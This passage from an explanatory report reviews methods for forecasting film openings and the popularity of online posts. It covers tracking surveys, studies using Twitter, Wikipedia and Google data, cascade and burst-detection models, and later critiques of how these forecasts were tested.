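Studios also buy forecasts known as *tracking*. The New York Times (2024) explains that tracking companies survey people of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and regions, then compare the results with those for similar past films. The forecast falls between the openings of the least and most successful of these films, say $30 million and $70 million, and an unusual premise or a popular star moves it up or down within that range. The method therefore can't predict that a film will do far better than similar ones did. In Chicago Booth's *Searching for a Hit Movie*, the marketing professor Pradeep Chintagunta adds that the samples tend to be small and cover only some regions, and that people often don't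 do what they said they would.

The Hollywood Stock Exchange is a market where people use play money to trade shares in forthcoming films. Players buy shares when they expect a film to do better than its price implies. This pushes the price up, so the price is their collective forecast. After the opening weekend, the exchange adjusts the price to match the film's takings.

Models based on a film's characteristics have been less accurate. Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész (2012), in *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success*, describe two. Sharda and Delen sorted films into nine groups, from "flop" to "blockbuster". Their model put 36.9% of the test films in the right group, and 75.2% in the right group or an adjacent one. Joshi and colleagues combined facts about each film with the wording of early reviews, and reached an R-squared of 0.671.

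### Early work with blogs and news

The 2005 work on blogs by Gruhl and colleagues was about books rather than films. A year later, Mishne and Glance found that the tone of blog posts written about films before release was too weakly related to sales to support a forecast. In 2009, Zhang and Skiena combined news coverage with facts from the film database IMDb, and accounted for takings with an R-squared of 0.788.

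Chintagunta and his co-authors later examined the number and tone of blog posts separately. Films with more advertising and more blog posts before release had bigger openings, but the tone of the posts made little difference. After release, takings were related to the tone of the posts but no longer to their number.

### Twitter against the Hollywood Stock Exchange

Asur and Huberman collected 2.89 million tweets by 1.2 million users about 24 films that opened widely in the United States between November 2009 and February 2010. The tweets ran from a week before each film's release to two weeks after it, but they used only those from the week before release to forecast its opening weekend.

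A regression estimated each film's opening takings from the number of cinemas showing it and the number of tweets per hour about it on each of the seven days before release. A second regression used the film's prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange in place of the tweets.

| Inputs | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|
| Average tweets per hour over the week | 0.80 |
| Tweets per hour on each of the seven days | 0.93 |
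| The same, plus number of cinemas | 0.973 |
| Exchange prices, plus number of cinemas | 0.965 |

The researchers concluded that tweets consistently outperform the exchange. Going by the two scores, the typical error with tweets was about 12% smaller. But they measured both errors on the same films they used to fit the equations, and held none back for a test. The tweets all came before release, but the coefficients depended on the takings of all 24 films, including the one being estimated, so nobody could have used that equation to forecast *New Moon* in November 2009.

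Eight inputs are also a lot for 24 films. Eight columns of random numbers would give an average R-squared of about 0.35. The adjusted figure corrects for this on average, but it doesn't show how well the equation would predict a new film's takings. In a further test, the researchers estimated every film's takings on a given weekend from nine inputs and reported values from 0.92 to 0.97. For the first weekend tested, in mid-January, only 16 of the 24 films had come out.

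A few hits can also dominate R-squared, because it squares the differences in dollars. A film that takes $120 million more than the average contributes 144 times as much to the total variation as one that takes $10 million more. An equation can therefore have a high R-squared because it separates hits from flops, even if it compares films of similar size poorly.

*Avatar* had 1,213 tweets an hour and *New Moon* had 1,366, so scaling *New Moon*'s takings by the number of tweets would predict about $126 million for *Avatar*, 64% more than the $77 million it took. The equation that treats the seven days separately can fit both films better because it also uses how tweets built up during the week. But the sample has only two films that big, so we can't tell whether the same pattern would hold for a third.

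The study also gives no result for the number of cinemas alone, and it never puts tweets and exchange prices in the same equation, so it can't show what tweets add to either, which a studio would need to know. The researchers tested whether tweets could predict the exchange's price after the opening weekend, and again tweets did slightly better than earlier prices. But the exchange sets that price from the actual takings, so this is nearly the same test as predicting the takings.

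Some of the tweets probably reflect the studio's own marketing. In the week before release, 39.5% contained a link, often to a trailer or other promotional material. A regression of takings on the number of links had an adjusted R-squared of only 0.39, so the tweets reflected more than promotion. But a fair baseline would include the marketing budget, especially as studios or fans can deliberately inflate the number of posts.

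With so few films, a better test would use one or two inputs, such as average tweets per hour and the number of cinemas. The forecaster would refit the equation after each release and forecast the next film, as Choi and Varian did each month. Using the logarithm of takings would stop the biggest hits from dominating.

### Volume before release, tone afterwards

Asur and Huberman also trained software to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Tone improved their estimates only after a film had opened. For the second weekend, average tweets per hour alone gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.79. Adding the number of cinemas raised it to 0.83, while adding the ratio of positive to negative tweets instead raised it to 0.92.

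The tone of tweets might help forecast takings, as two films that opened on the same day illustrate. *The Blind Side* had about five positive tweets for each negative one before release and almost ten afterwards, and its weekend takings rose from $34 million to $40.1 million. *New Moon*'s ratio fell from 6.3 to 5, and its takings fell from $142 million to $42 million.

However, the regression left out each film's first-weekend takings, which a forecaster would know by the second weekend. Halving those takings would have predicted $71 million for *New Moon* and $17 million for *The Blind Side* on the second weekend. Tone could well have improved on those predictions, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

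Tone is not very informative before release because nearly everyone who posts about a forthcoming film is looking forward to it. Wong, Sen and Chiang (2012), in *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won't Tell the Whole Story?*, sorted tweets by whether the writer had seen the film. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by about 15 to 1 among people who had not seen it, and by about 3 to 1 among those who had. The number of posts shows how many people have noticed a film, and tone becomes informative once some of them have seen it.

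Wong and colleagues gathered tweets about 34 films in February and March 2012. They filtered 12 million tweets down to the 1.77 million that contained a title, but 51% of those were irrelevant or not in English. *The Help* was a typical problem because people also tweet "thanks for the help". Their software classified relevance correctly 93% of the time but tone only 78%. Asur and Huberman reported 98% for tone, but they had trained and tested their software only on tweets that three people had labelled identically, which are easier to classify.

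Twitter users were also unrepresentative. They were more positive about new films than users of IMDb and the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and slightly less positive about films nominated for the main Oscars.

Wong and colleagues measured a film's hype by dividing the number of positive tweets from people who had not yet seen it by the number from people who had. They compared this ratio and the film's IMDb rating with whether it had taken $50 million. Every film that scored high on both measures had reached that figure. But so had *Journey 2*, which scored low on both, and films that scored high on only one had mixed results. The researchers concluded that scores from Twitter and review sites don't necessarily make takings predictable.

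Their paper tests a different claim from Asur and Huberman's, although it is sometimes read as a refutation of their work. It uses a ratio rather than the number of tweets, and takings to date rather than those of the opening weekend. It gives good evidence that tweets are a biased sample of opinion, but little evidence about whether tweets per hour can forecast opening-weekend takings.

### Wikipedia and a stricter test

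Mestyán and colleagues used Wikipedia, where each film has its own page, so there is no need to guess whether "help" means *The Help*. They found pages for 312 of the 535 films shown in the United States in 2010, many of them created long before release. For each page they counted:

- views
- editors
- edits
- edits with consecutive changes by the same person counted as one

They added the number of cinemas and fitted a regression for each day before release. They tested it by predicting the takings of each tenth of the films from a regression fitted to the other nine-tenths. With all five inputs, the R-squared was 0.77 about a month before release. Page views alone predicted takings roughly as well as the number of cinemas alone, and the two together were clearly better than either. The Twitter study lacks this comparison, which suggests that page views contain information that the cinema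 count does not.

The researchers then applied their method to Asur and Huberman's 24 films, fitting and testing on the same films. R-squared reached 0.94 a few days before release, compared with 0.98 for Twitter, and was already above 0.925 a month before release. At that same one-month lead time, similar Wikipedia data had scored only 0.77 on 312 films when tested on films not used for fitting. The choice of films and the lack of held-out data may likewise account for much of Twitter's high score.

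The equation behind the 0.77 uses the number of cinemas on the opening weekend, which distributors may still be changing a month earlier. It also did much worse for less successful films, and it predicted negative takings for some very unpopular ones.

*Prediction of Foreign Box Office Revenues Based on Wikipedia Page Activity* (de Silva and Compton, 2014) repeated the work with newer films and other countries, using only page views and the number of screens. Both researchers were at HRL Laboratories, which had also built one of the protest-forecasting systems. The table gives the best R-squared they reached on any day before release.

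| Country | Films | Best R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 325 | 0.61 |
| Australia | 118 | 0.57 |
| Germany | 105 | 0.45 |
| United Kingdom | 141 | 0.34 |
| Japan | 95 | 0.30 |

In Japan, the equation often predicted twice what a film took. In Britain, it was most accurate 50 days before release and got worse as the date approached. The researchers suspect this is because Americans, Britons and Australians all read the English Wikipedia, so if a film opens first in the United States, American readers push up page views at the wrong time for a British forecast.

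That can't be the whole explanation, because Australia has the same problem and the method worked nearly as well there as in the United States. It also worked badly in Germany and Japan, which have Wikipedias in their own languages. People there may use Wikipedia less when choosing a film. De Silva and Compton sensibly advise testing the method on a country's past data before using it there.

### Google's 94%

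In June 2013, Google (2013) announced that it could predict opening weekends four weeks ahead "with 94% accuracy". Its study, *Quantifying Movie Magic with Google Search*, covered 99 of the biggest films of 2012. Celluloid Junkie, a website about the cinema business, lists what went into each model:

| Forecast | Inputs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening weekend, four weeks ahead | Searches for the trailer, franchise status, season | 94% |
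| Opening weekend, one day ahead | Searches, clicks on search advertisements, number of cinemas, franchise status | 92% |
| Later weekends | Clicks on advertisements, number of cinemas, previous weekend's takings, audience score on Rotten Tomatoes | – |

Calling the 94% "accuracy" is misleading. De Silva and Compton read it as an R-squared, the share of the variation in takings that the model explained, so it does not mean that the forecasts were within 6% of the takings. Searches alone explained 70% of the variation, so franchise status, season and the other inputs contributed a good deal to the 94%.

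Google chose the 99 films because they had succeeded. A forecast from searches would fail for a film that people searched for but didn't go to see, and such a film would probably not be on the list. The published accounts also mention no held-out films. Celluloid Junkie points out that nobody outside Google could check the models, because Google did not publish the search figures behind them.

The study also promoted Google's main product, according to the website. Google reported that a film with 20,000 more clicks on its search advertisements than a similar film would take up to $7.5 million more on its opening weekend. That is up to $375 a click, far more than one person spends on tickets. The clicks must therefore mostly be a sign of wider interest, and a studio that bought 20,000 extra clicks should not expect them to bring in another $7.5 million.

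Three years earlier, Goel and colleagues had compared searches with public data on budgets and cinemas, and usually found that combining the two improved forecasts only modestly. Google's study doesn't overturn that result, because it doesn't report how accurate its forecasts would have been without searches.

### What rival films add

Kim, Hong and Kang (2017), in *Box Office Forecasting considering Competitive Environment and Word-of-Mouth in Social Networks*, compared box office forecasts for 175 films in South Korea. They started with the number of cinema seats available on the day of release, then added online mentions from the three weeks before release, data on the five leading films already showing, or both. Each film's forecast came from an equation fitted to the other 174.

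The table gives the average error as a percentage of each film's actual result.

| Inputs | First week | First two weeks | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats only | 84% | 84% | 55% |
| Seats and online mentions | 75% | 53% | 46% |
| Seats and rival films | 44% | 62% | 47% |
| All three | 35% | 46% | 37% |

For predicting first-week takings, knowing about rival films helped far more than knowing what people were saying online. Online mentions became more useful over longer periods. Adding them to an equation that already included rival films cut the error by 20% for the first week and 26% for the first two weeks. Combining three machine-learning methods reduced the first-week error further, to 31%.

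These gains are probably somewhat too large. The researchers chose the best inputs from 50 candidates, and the paper doesn't describe repeating that choice each time with the film being forecast left out. They also excluded films with fewer than 100,000 viewers, which a forecaster could not have identified beforehand, and films whose title is a single common word, such as "mother". Some of the data on seats and rivals comes from the day of release, when it is too late to change a marketing campaign. Even so, an average error of 35% is a more realistic guide to how hard the task is than an R-squared of 0.97.

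### Tracking in 2025 and 2026

Film forecasts still go badly wrong. Three weeks before Disney's live-action remake of *Moana* opened in July 2026, tracking pointed to an opening of $85 million, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Weekend Box Office* (2026). By the final week the forecast had fallen to between $60 million and $70 million, which was still 40% to 63% more than the $43 million the film took. Fuster's *Disney's Next Box Office Test* (2026) was still reporting a forecast of more than $60 million on 8 July, two days before the opening weekend.

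Rotten Tomatoes suggests that audiences had heeded the poor reviews, which called the film a near copy of the original. This explanation is plausible and would account for a survey three weeks earlier missing the problem, but it was made after the fact.

Tracking was more accurate for *Digger*, a Tom Cruise film released that autumn. *The Weekend Box Office Is Even Worse News Than Expected* (Rawden, 2026) reports that for weeks tracking had pointed to a weak opening, and that the actual opening was even weaker.

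S&P Global (2025) lists *Minecraft* as a film that exceeded expectations in 2025 and Pixar's *Elio* as a disappointment. OPB's *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* (2026) describes *Obsession* and *Backrooms*, two unexpected low-budget hits by YouTube creators that together took $460 million in North America. Tracking companies have few good comparisons for films like these. Their makers' online following might have helped with forecasting, though we can't tell from two hits how many other YouTube creators' films would have looked equally promising.

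Errors for single films partly cancel out over a season. No Film School's *The Summer Box Office is Way Lower Than Expected* compares a predicted $4 billion for summer 2025 with a likely total of about $3.75 billion. That 6% error is much smaller than the one for *Moana*.

These cases can't show how accurate tracking is on average, because journalists write about the misses. A researcher would need to save the tracking figure for every film a fixed number of days before release, then test whether searches or posts improved on it. The gain may be small, since tracking companies can use the same signals. TheWrap's *Google Says Search, Ad Data Predict Box-Office Performance* reported that studios and market researchers were already consulting Google's search trends in 2013.

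### Real-money markets

In 2010, after lobbying by the studios, the US Congress banned trading in box-office futures as part of the Dodd–Frank financial reform. Such trading would have let people risk their own money on film takings, unlike the Hollywood Stock Exchange. TheWrap's *The Reset* (2026) puts media and entertainment at only 3% of the volume on prediction markets.

Much of that trading concerns other outcomes. Kalshi reported $48.4 million in trades on the 2026 Oscars by 10 March, and it also offers contracts on films' Rotten Tomatoes scores. In The Ankler's *Gamblers Are Making Big Money Off Your Movie. And It's 100% Legal*, one trader describes betting on a low score for the film *IF* after watching the trailer and reading early reactions on the film site Letterboxd. Some traders therefore already use online posts to decide their bets, so a forecaster who combines posts with market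 prices may be counting the same information twice.

Markets on opening weekends are much smaller. Struct's *Will Toy Story 5 have the best domestic opening weekend in 2026* lists one with 361 traders and $173,000 in trades, and Struct lists a similar market on *Avengers: Doomsday* with 635 traders and $141,000. Traders in both bet only on which film will have the year's biggest opening, so neither price gives a forecast in dollars. The people who know most may also be unable to trade. The terms for one film-score contract, on Robinhood's *Primetime · Rotten Tomatoes score*, bar anyone with important non-public information.

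### Language models and opening weekends

*ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could pick which of four ranges a film's opening takings would fall into. The test used 124 films released since the start of 2026, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.5 was right 77.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.0%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on questions about older films reached 83.9%. The gap between the best two is only six films, so it could easily be luck.

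These scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but they may not measure forecasting. The researchers built each question from other facts in a film's record, and their database includes ratings and reviews, which mostly appear after release. They compared the models only with other language models, not with a regression on the number of cinemas. On a separate question about films' commercial outcome, GPT-5.5 scored 30.7% and Gemini 35.1%, not far above guessing.

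The benchmark also shows why tests on old films are unreliable. Across all the film, game and music tasks, excluding those about individual users, GPT-5.5 scored 72.9% on titles released before December 2023 and 55.0% on titles from 2026, probably because it had read about the earlier ones. The small trained model's score fell by only 4.7 points.

A more basic error is to include the outcome in the model's input. *Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (2025) combines a language model's analysis of opinion with equations borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which interest spreads from person to person like an infection. The paper defines a film's success by its opening-weekend takings, but it includes those takings in the description of each film that it gives the language model. Such a model might help to estimate what a film will earn later in its run, but it can't forecast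 the opening.

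## Predicting which posts and topics will surge

A studio knows its film's budget and release date months ahead. Most online posts have neither, and few attract much attention. Forecasters therefore often wait until people have started to view or share a post, which makes the problem much easier than picking a hit beforehand. A claim that popularity is predictable can refer to any of three tasks:

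| Task | What the forecaster can see | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a surge under way | Counts up to now | The usual rate |
| Forecast the final size of a surge that has begun | The first views, votes or shares | The early count times typical growth |
| Pick in advance what will surge | The content and its author | The author's past average |

### Detecting a surge under way

Daily counts fluctuate, so a rule that flags every day above a fixed level will pick up isolated spikes and split one long surge into several. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) avoids this by assuming that a stream of messages is always in either a slow or a fast state, and by penalizing switches between the two.

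If each message has an exact time, the method finds the sequence of states that makes this total as small as possible:

number of switches × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) + sum of −ln *f*(gap).

Here *p* is the chance of a switch between one message and the next, and *f*(gap) is the probability density of the observed gap between messages in the assumed state. Short gaps are more likely in the fast state, so assuming that state for them lowers the second part of the total. With *p* at 0.1, each switch adds ln 9, or about 2.2, so one or two short gaps usually don't justify a switch.

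A second version handles counts that arrive in batches, such as posts per day. The slow state's rate, *p*₀, is the share of all posts in the period that contain the word of interest. The fast state's rate, *p*₁, is *s* times as high, where the user chooses *s*. Entering the fast state adds a penalty of ln *n*, where *n* is the number of batches, and leaving it adds no penalty.

Suppose users write 1,000 posts a day for ten days, and 150 of the 10,000 posts contain the word "boycott". Then *p*₀ is 1.5%, and with *s* = 2, *p*₁ is 3%. For a day with *r* matching posts, the evidence for the fast state is

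*r* × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1,000 − *r*) × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

| Day | Posts with the word | Evidence for the fast state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −9.7 |
| 2 | 24 | +1.7 |
| 3 | 9 | −9.0 |
| 4 | 7 | −10.4 |
| 5 | 26 | +3.1 |
| 6 | 20 | −1.2 |
| 7 | 28 | +4.5 |
| 8 | 10 | −8.3 |
| 9 | 9 | −9.0 |
| 10 | 9 | −9.0 |

Entering the fast state carries a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3. The gain from day 2 is only 1.7, so it doesn't count as a burst. The combined gain from days 5 to 7 is 6.4, well above the penalty. Leaving the fast state for day 6 would avoid a loss of 1.2 but add another 2.3 penalty for re-entry, so the method treats the three days as one burst. A simple rule that flagged any day at least 50% above average would have given three separate alerts, on days 2, 5 and 7.

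The result depends on *s*, and with *s* = 3 these ten days contain no burst. The result also depends on when the user runs the method, because later data change both *p*₀ and the entry cost. If run at the end of day 5, the method would have labelled day 2 a burst as well as day 5. Someone who wants live alerts should therefore set the usual rate and the entry cost from an earlier period and keep them fixed.

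Kleinberg tested the method on his own email, the titles of research papers and American presidents' annual addresses. The strongest bursts in the titles of database papers included "xml" from 1999, but also "data" in the late 1970s, partly because many people then wrote "database" as two words. He judged the results by whether they made sense and did not count false alarms against a record of outcomes.

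Software exists for both versions. Binder's *kleinberg {bursts}* documents an R program for individually timed events, and *BURST DETECTION* describes a Python package for batches. Binder's program dates a burst from the event before the change of state, so the start date it reports is earlier than anyone could have issued an alert.

### From early views to final views

A burst detector doesn't estimate how large a surge will become. Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, did this for YouTube videos and for stories on Digg, a site where users voted for links they liked. Their relation is

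ln(final count) = ln(early count) + ln *r* + random error.

The final count is the early count multiplied by a typical growth factor, *r*, and a random factor. For YouTube, *r* was 2.13 between day 7 and day 30, so a video with 1,000 views after a week would typically have about 2,130 by day 30. For Digg, *r* was 5.92 between the first hour and day 30.

Logarithms help because the errors grow with the count. Two videos can both easily finish 50% above their forecasts, but if one has a thousand times as many views, its error in views is far larger. On YouTube, the correlation between views after five days and after 30 days was about 0.7 for raw counts and 0.92 for their logarithms.

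The time of day also matters. A Digg story that reached the front page at noon received about 400 votes in two hours, compared with 200 for one that reached it at midnight. Szabo and Huberman therefore measured time on Digg in votes, counting every 5,478 votes on front-page stories as one "hour".

The best growth factor depends on how the user measures error. Suppose one video has half its final views after a week, and another has a quarter. Their growth factors are 2 and 4, with an average of 3. But to minimise the squared percentage error, the forecaster should use

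sum of early shares / sum of squared early shares = 0.75/0.3125 = 2.4.

The lower factor is better because a forecast can be too high by any percentage, but too low by at most 100%.

Szabo and Huberman report reaching "10% accuracy" after about two hours on Digg and ten days on YouTube. Digg stories were mostly news and gained few votes after the first day or two, while people kept finding YouTube videos through searches. So much of the surge was over by the time a Digg forecast became very accurate. The 10% may also understate the typical error, because the paper squares its relative error. If the 10% is on that scale, the typical error is about 32%.

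The Digg test properly used later stories than those used for fitting. But it included only stories that had reached the front page, about 7% of submissions. According to the paper, its calculations also leave out a group of stories that stalled early, about 11% of those on the front page. The researchers identified this group by comparing early votes with votes at 30 days, which would not be available when making a forecast.

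Early votes can also mislead if they come from a narrow group. *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (2010) notes that Digg stories with more early votes from fans, the site's name for followers, tended to end up less popular. Forecasts may therefore improve if they consider who voted as well as the number of votes.

### Whether a chain of shares will double

EMBERS used cascades of protest talk as a signal of unrest, whereas the task here is to predict how large a cascade of shares will grow. Most cascades are tiny, so predicting their final size has the same base-rate problem as predicting rare outbreaks.

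Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 public Facebook photos, each with at least five shares. About 9% reached 100 shares, so a forecaster who always predicted that a photo would fall short would have been right 91% of the time. To solve this problem, the researchers asked whether a cascade with *k* shares would reach the median final size of all cascades that got as far as *k*. By definition, half do, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

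The median turned out to be about 2*k*. Large cascades roughly follow a power law, in which the share of cascades of size *k* that go on to reach size *x* is

(*k*/*x*)^(*α* − 1).

On Facebook, *α* was about 2, so the share is about *k*/*x*, which equals one half when *x* is 2*k*. Predicting whether a cascade will reach the median is therefore nearly the same as predicting whether it will double.

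Once a photo had been shared five times, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether it would reach ten shares in 79.5% of cases. They also tested each type of information separately.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the views and shares | 78.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| The people who shared it | 73.0% |
| Shape of the cascade and sharers' connections | 67.1% |
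| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

Anyone monitoring a cascade knows how fast it is growing, so the baseline should be the accuracy achieved from timing alone. Even chance is the right baseline only for someone who knows nothing except that a photo has five shares. The average time between the most recent shares alone gave 73% accuracy, and all the timing information together gave 78%. Everything else added only 1.5 percentage points.

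The model did better on larger cascades, although it had to predict more growth for them. It was also more accurate for photos posted by companies, celebrities and other public pages (over 80%) than for those from ordinary users (just under 70%). Pages started 81% of the cascades, so the overall accuracy mainly reflects their photos. The test split the photos at random within a single month, so it doesn't show how long the model would have stayed accurate.

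"Final" size here means size after 28 days. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues later followed Facebook cascades for much longer in *Do Cascades Recur?* (2016) and found that many large ones faded and then surged again. A forecast of final size therefore needs an end date.

### Picking hits before anyone shares them

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call the use of early shares in prediction "peeking". A publisher can use early shares to choose which post to promote next, but not to decide what to write. Martin, Hofman and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the number of retweets using only what was known when someone posted a link.

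Their data covered 852 million tweets from February 2015. They fitted the models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. The table gives each model's R-squared.

| Information used | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Content, including how earlier tweets of the same link had done | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| Author's past retweets added | 0.42 |
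| Best result, on tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The author's average number of past retweets predicted almost as well on its own as all the information combined. The topic and other content measures therefore added very little to a simple projection from past figures. However, the researchers described content mainly by its website, subject category and the words in its title. Measures that captured the humour in a joke or what made a photo striking might have added more.

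To estimate how much of the remaining variation was chance, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They knew exactly who posted each item and how contagious it was, meaning the average number of new people each sharer passed it to. When all items were equally contagious, a forecaster with this information could reach an R-squared of at most about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% between items, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how contagious each item was. More contagious items produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more by chance.

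Imperfect knowledge lowered the limit too. When items were equally contagious but the forecaster's estimates were off by 30% instead of 20%, R-squared fell from 0.8 to below 0.6. These figures come from a simulation that ignored the tendency of a person's friends to share interests and know one another, so the real limits may differ. As with hit films, a few huge cascades can dominate R-squared, so a model might rank ordinary posts better than we would expect from an R-squared of 0.48.

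The average reach of many posts is much easier to predict than the reach of a single post. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study with an R-squared of about 0.34 for individual cascades, but about 0.98 when comparing average predicted and actual sizes. A publisher could therefore estimate the typical reach of many similar posts without knowing which one would spread widely.

### The same songs in eight worlds

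Nobody can post the same tweet twice under identical conditions, so the Twitter data can't show how much of an outcome was luck. A 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, came close to this kind of repetition with music. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked.

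The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The social condition consisted of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition as a measure of its quality.

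They measured unpredictability by how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. If a song had 2%, 5% and 8% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 6 and 3 percentage points, an average of 4. They averaged the differences across every pair of the eight worlds, then across all the songs. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group in two and measured the differences between the halves.

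Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the website listed them from most to least downloaded, and success became even more unequal and less predictable. Some of that increase may have come from people clicking on songs because of their position rather than their popularity, though most real platforms also place popular items higher.

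A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false popularity on 12,207 participants. The researchers reversed the true ranking so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts from early counts, because a seller who buys fake downloads may change both the counts and the outcome.

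The music experiment and the Twitter study make each other more convincing. In the Twitter study, Martin and colleagues could not tell whether the variation they failed to predict came from luck or missing information. In the music experiment, the songs were the same in every world and the researchers assigned people at random, so better information about the songs or people could not have removed the differences between worlds. The Twitter study also found that prediction was poor, but on a real platform and with far more data. Watts worked on both studies, but their methods are so different that they are unlikely to share an error.

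In a 2014 paper, Cheng and colleagues found 983 groups of identical photos that different users or pages had uploaded to Facebook. Copies of the same photo often had very different success. Yet given data on the first shares, their model picked the most successful of ten copies 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Early luck can therefore make a hit hard to pick in advance and still leave its later growth fairly predictable.

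Neither the experiment nor the Twitter study establishes a maximum accuracy for real platforms. The 0.48 is the best result from one set of models, and the experiment had no advertising, news coverage or friends' recommendations. Both studies also concern individual items rather than topics. A forecaster who knows when a cup final or film release will happen can predict a surge in posts about the event without knowing which post people will share.

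### Whether richer models have moved the limit

Since 2016, researchers have built much more complex models, many of them neural networks that use the whole structure of a cascade. But many studies tested them on random splits of the data. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested seven models with the data split in time order. On citations of physics papers, the errors were 38% to 151% higher than with a random split, and a different model performed best. On the other three datasets, the same model performed best with either split, though the lower rankings changed.

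Not all of the increase comes from removing leaked information. In the random test, the models followed each paper from its publication, while in the time-ordered test they predicted citations over the next five years for papers of any age, which may be harder. The researchers' own lightweight model had the lowest error on all four datasets in time order, beating the next best model by 2% on Twitter and 65% on product promotions. The main comparison doesn't include a simple projection from each item's past count, so it can't show how much any of the models improved on one.

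*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison because it tested models both before and after the first replies. The paper's own model combines text, images, timing and the structure of the replies. The table gives this model's squared error, on a logarithmic scale, in predicting how many people would join a discussion.

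| Community | From the post alone | After watching replies | Time spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.443 | 0.248 | 20 minutes |
| Reddit, r/AMA | 0.622 | 0.290 | 60 minutes |
| Reddit, r/Gaming | 1.693 | 0.613 | 90 minutes |
| Reddit, r/Futurology | 1.859 | 0.439 | 180 minutes |

If the logarithms are natural, the typical error for r/Futurology fell from a factor of about four to about two. Some of this improvement is automatic, since people who have already joined count towards the final total. Cheng and colleagues' doubling question avoids this problem because it always concerns future growth.

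Timing was again the most useful information for predicting the size of a discussion. Removing it raised the error by 18.7%, while removing the text had only a mild effect. Text mattered more for predicting likes, where removing it raised the error by 16.5%. Likes were harder to predict. On r/Gaming, 90 minutes of replies reduced the error by only 20%. In a separate test on Bluesky, language models did worse than the researchers' model on every measure, whether they were given only instructions, a few similar examples or extra training.

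Richer models have clearly improved forecasts of surges that have already begun. In predicting the largest number of replies at any one level of a discussion, Sahu and colleagues' model had 19% to 33% less error than a simple neural network after the longest observation period, but only 1% to 13% less from the post alone.

Richer models therefore show little sign of predicting hits in advance any better, but nobody has tested this directly. Sahu and colleagues' prediction errors can't be compared with Martin and colleagues' R-squared of 0.48 because the platforms and measures differ. Sahu and colleagues' model also used the author's number of followers but not the success of the author's earlier posts, which was by far the best predictor on Twitter. A direct test would measure how much adding the new post's content to that past average improves a current model's predictions.

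## Keeping a forecast working as platforms and users change

A model that passes a fair test can still fail once it is in use. Companies close data sources or change how they count, and people change what they type and where. Many of these changes look like a real change in flu, unrest or interest in a film, so an operator needs a check for each one and a backup forecast.

### What a researcher can still obtain

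Twitter, now X, ended most free access to its data in 2023. According to TweetScout's *Why the X (Twitter) API Is So Expensive*, the new plans ran from $100 to more than $42,000 a month. In February 2026, X began charging by use. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that only "for good" public-utility apps keep free access. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, says commercial users still need an Enterprise plan.

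X now charges half a cent to read a post, so the 2.89 million tweets that Asur and Huberman collected would cost about $14,450. A request for a count of posts costs at most one cent. Daily counts for their 24 films in the week before release would cost less than $2, even with a separate request for each film and day. But forecasters need the text of the posts to filter out irrelevant ones and chatter about the news.

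Google also closed Correlate, which supplied ARGO's search terms, in 2019, after its data stopped in March 2017. *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements* (Zhong and Raghib, 2019) tested search-based trading strategies on simulated trades from 2008 to 2017. Two strategies with fixed search terms gained little after 2012, while one that took new terms from Correlate every week kept working. It returned 499%, compared with 61% for holding the shares throughout. The 499% excludes trading fees and includes the years used to tune the strategy, so it is probably much too high. The decline of the fixed-term strategies is the more useful result, because any list of search terms can become outdated. Djorno and colleagues now find new candidate terms through the "related queries" in Google Trends.

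| Source | What a researcher can get in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trends website | Free figures from 2004 onwards | Each download has its own scale |
| Google Trends API | Five years of figures on one consistent scale | Google selects the testers |
| X | Posts and counts, for a fee | Reading posts in bulk is expensive |
| Google's symptom searches | Daily US figures from August 2017 to November 2025 | No new data |
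| Google Correlate | Nothing | Closed |

In July 2025 Google (2025) announced an API that lets programs request Trends data directly, but in August 2026 it was still accepting only a limited number of applicants. Google's symptom data included the searches for loss of smell or taste that had helped to forecast Covid cases. *Google Symptoms*, documentation from the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the last update as 16 November 2025. For work on sudden surges, *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) offers a year of Google's real-time search trends from around the world.

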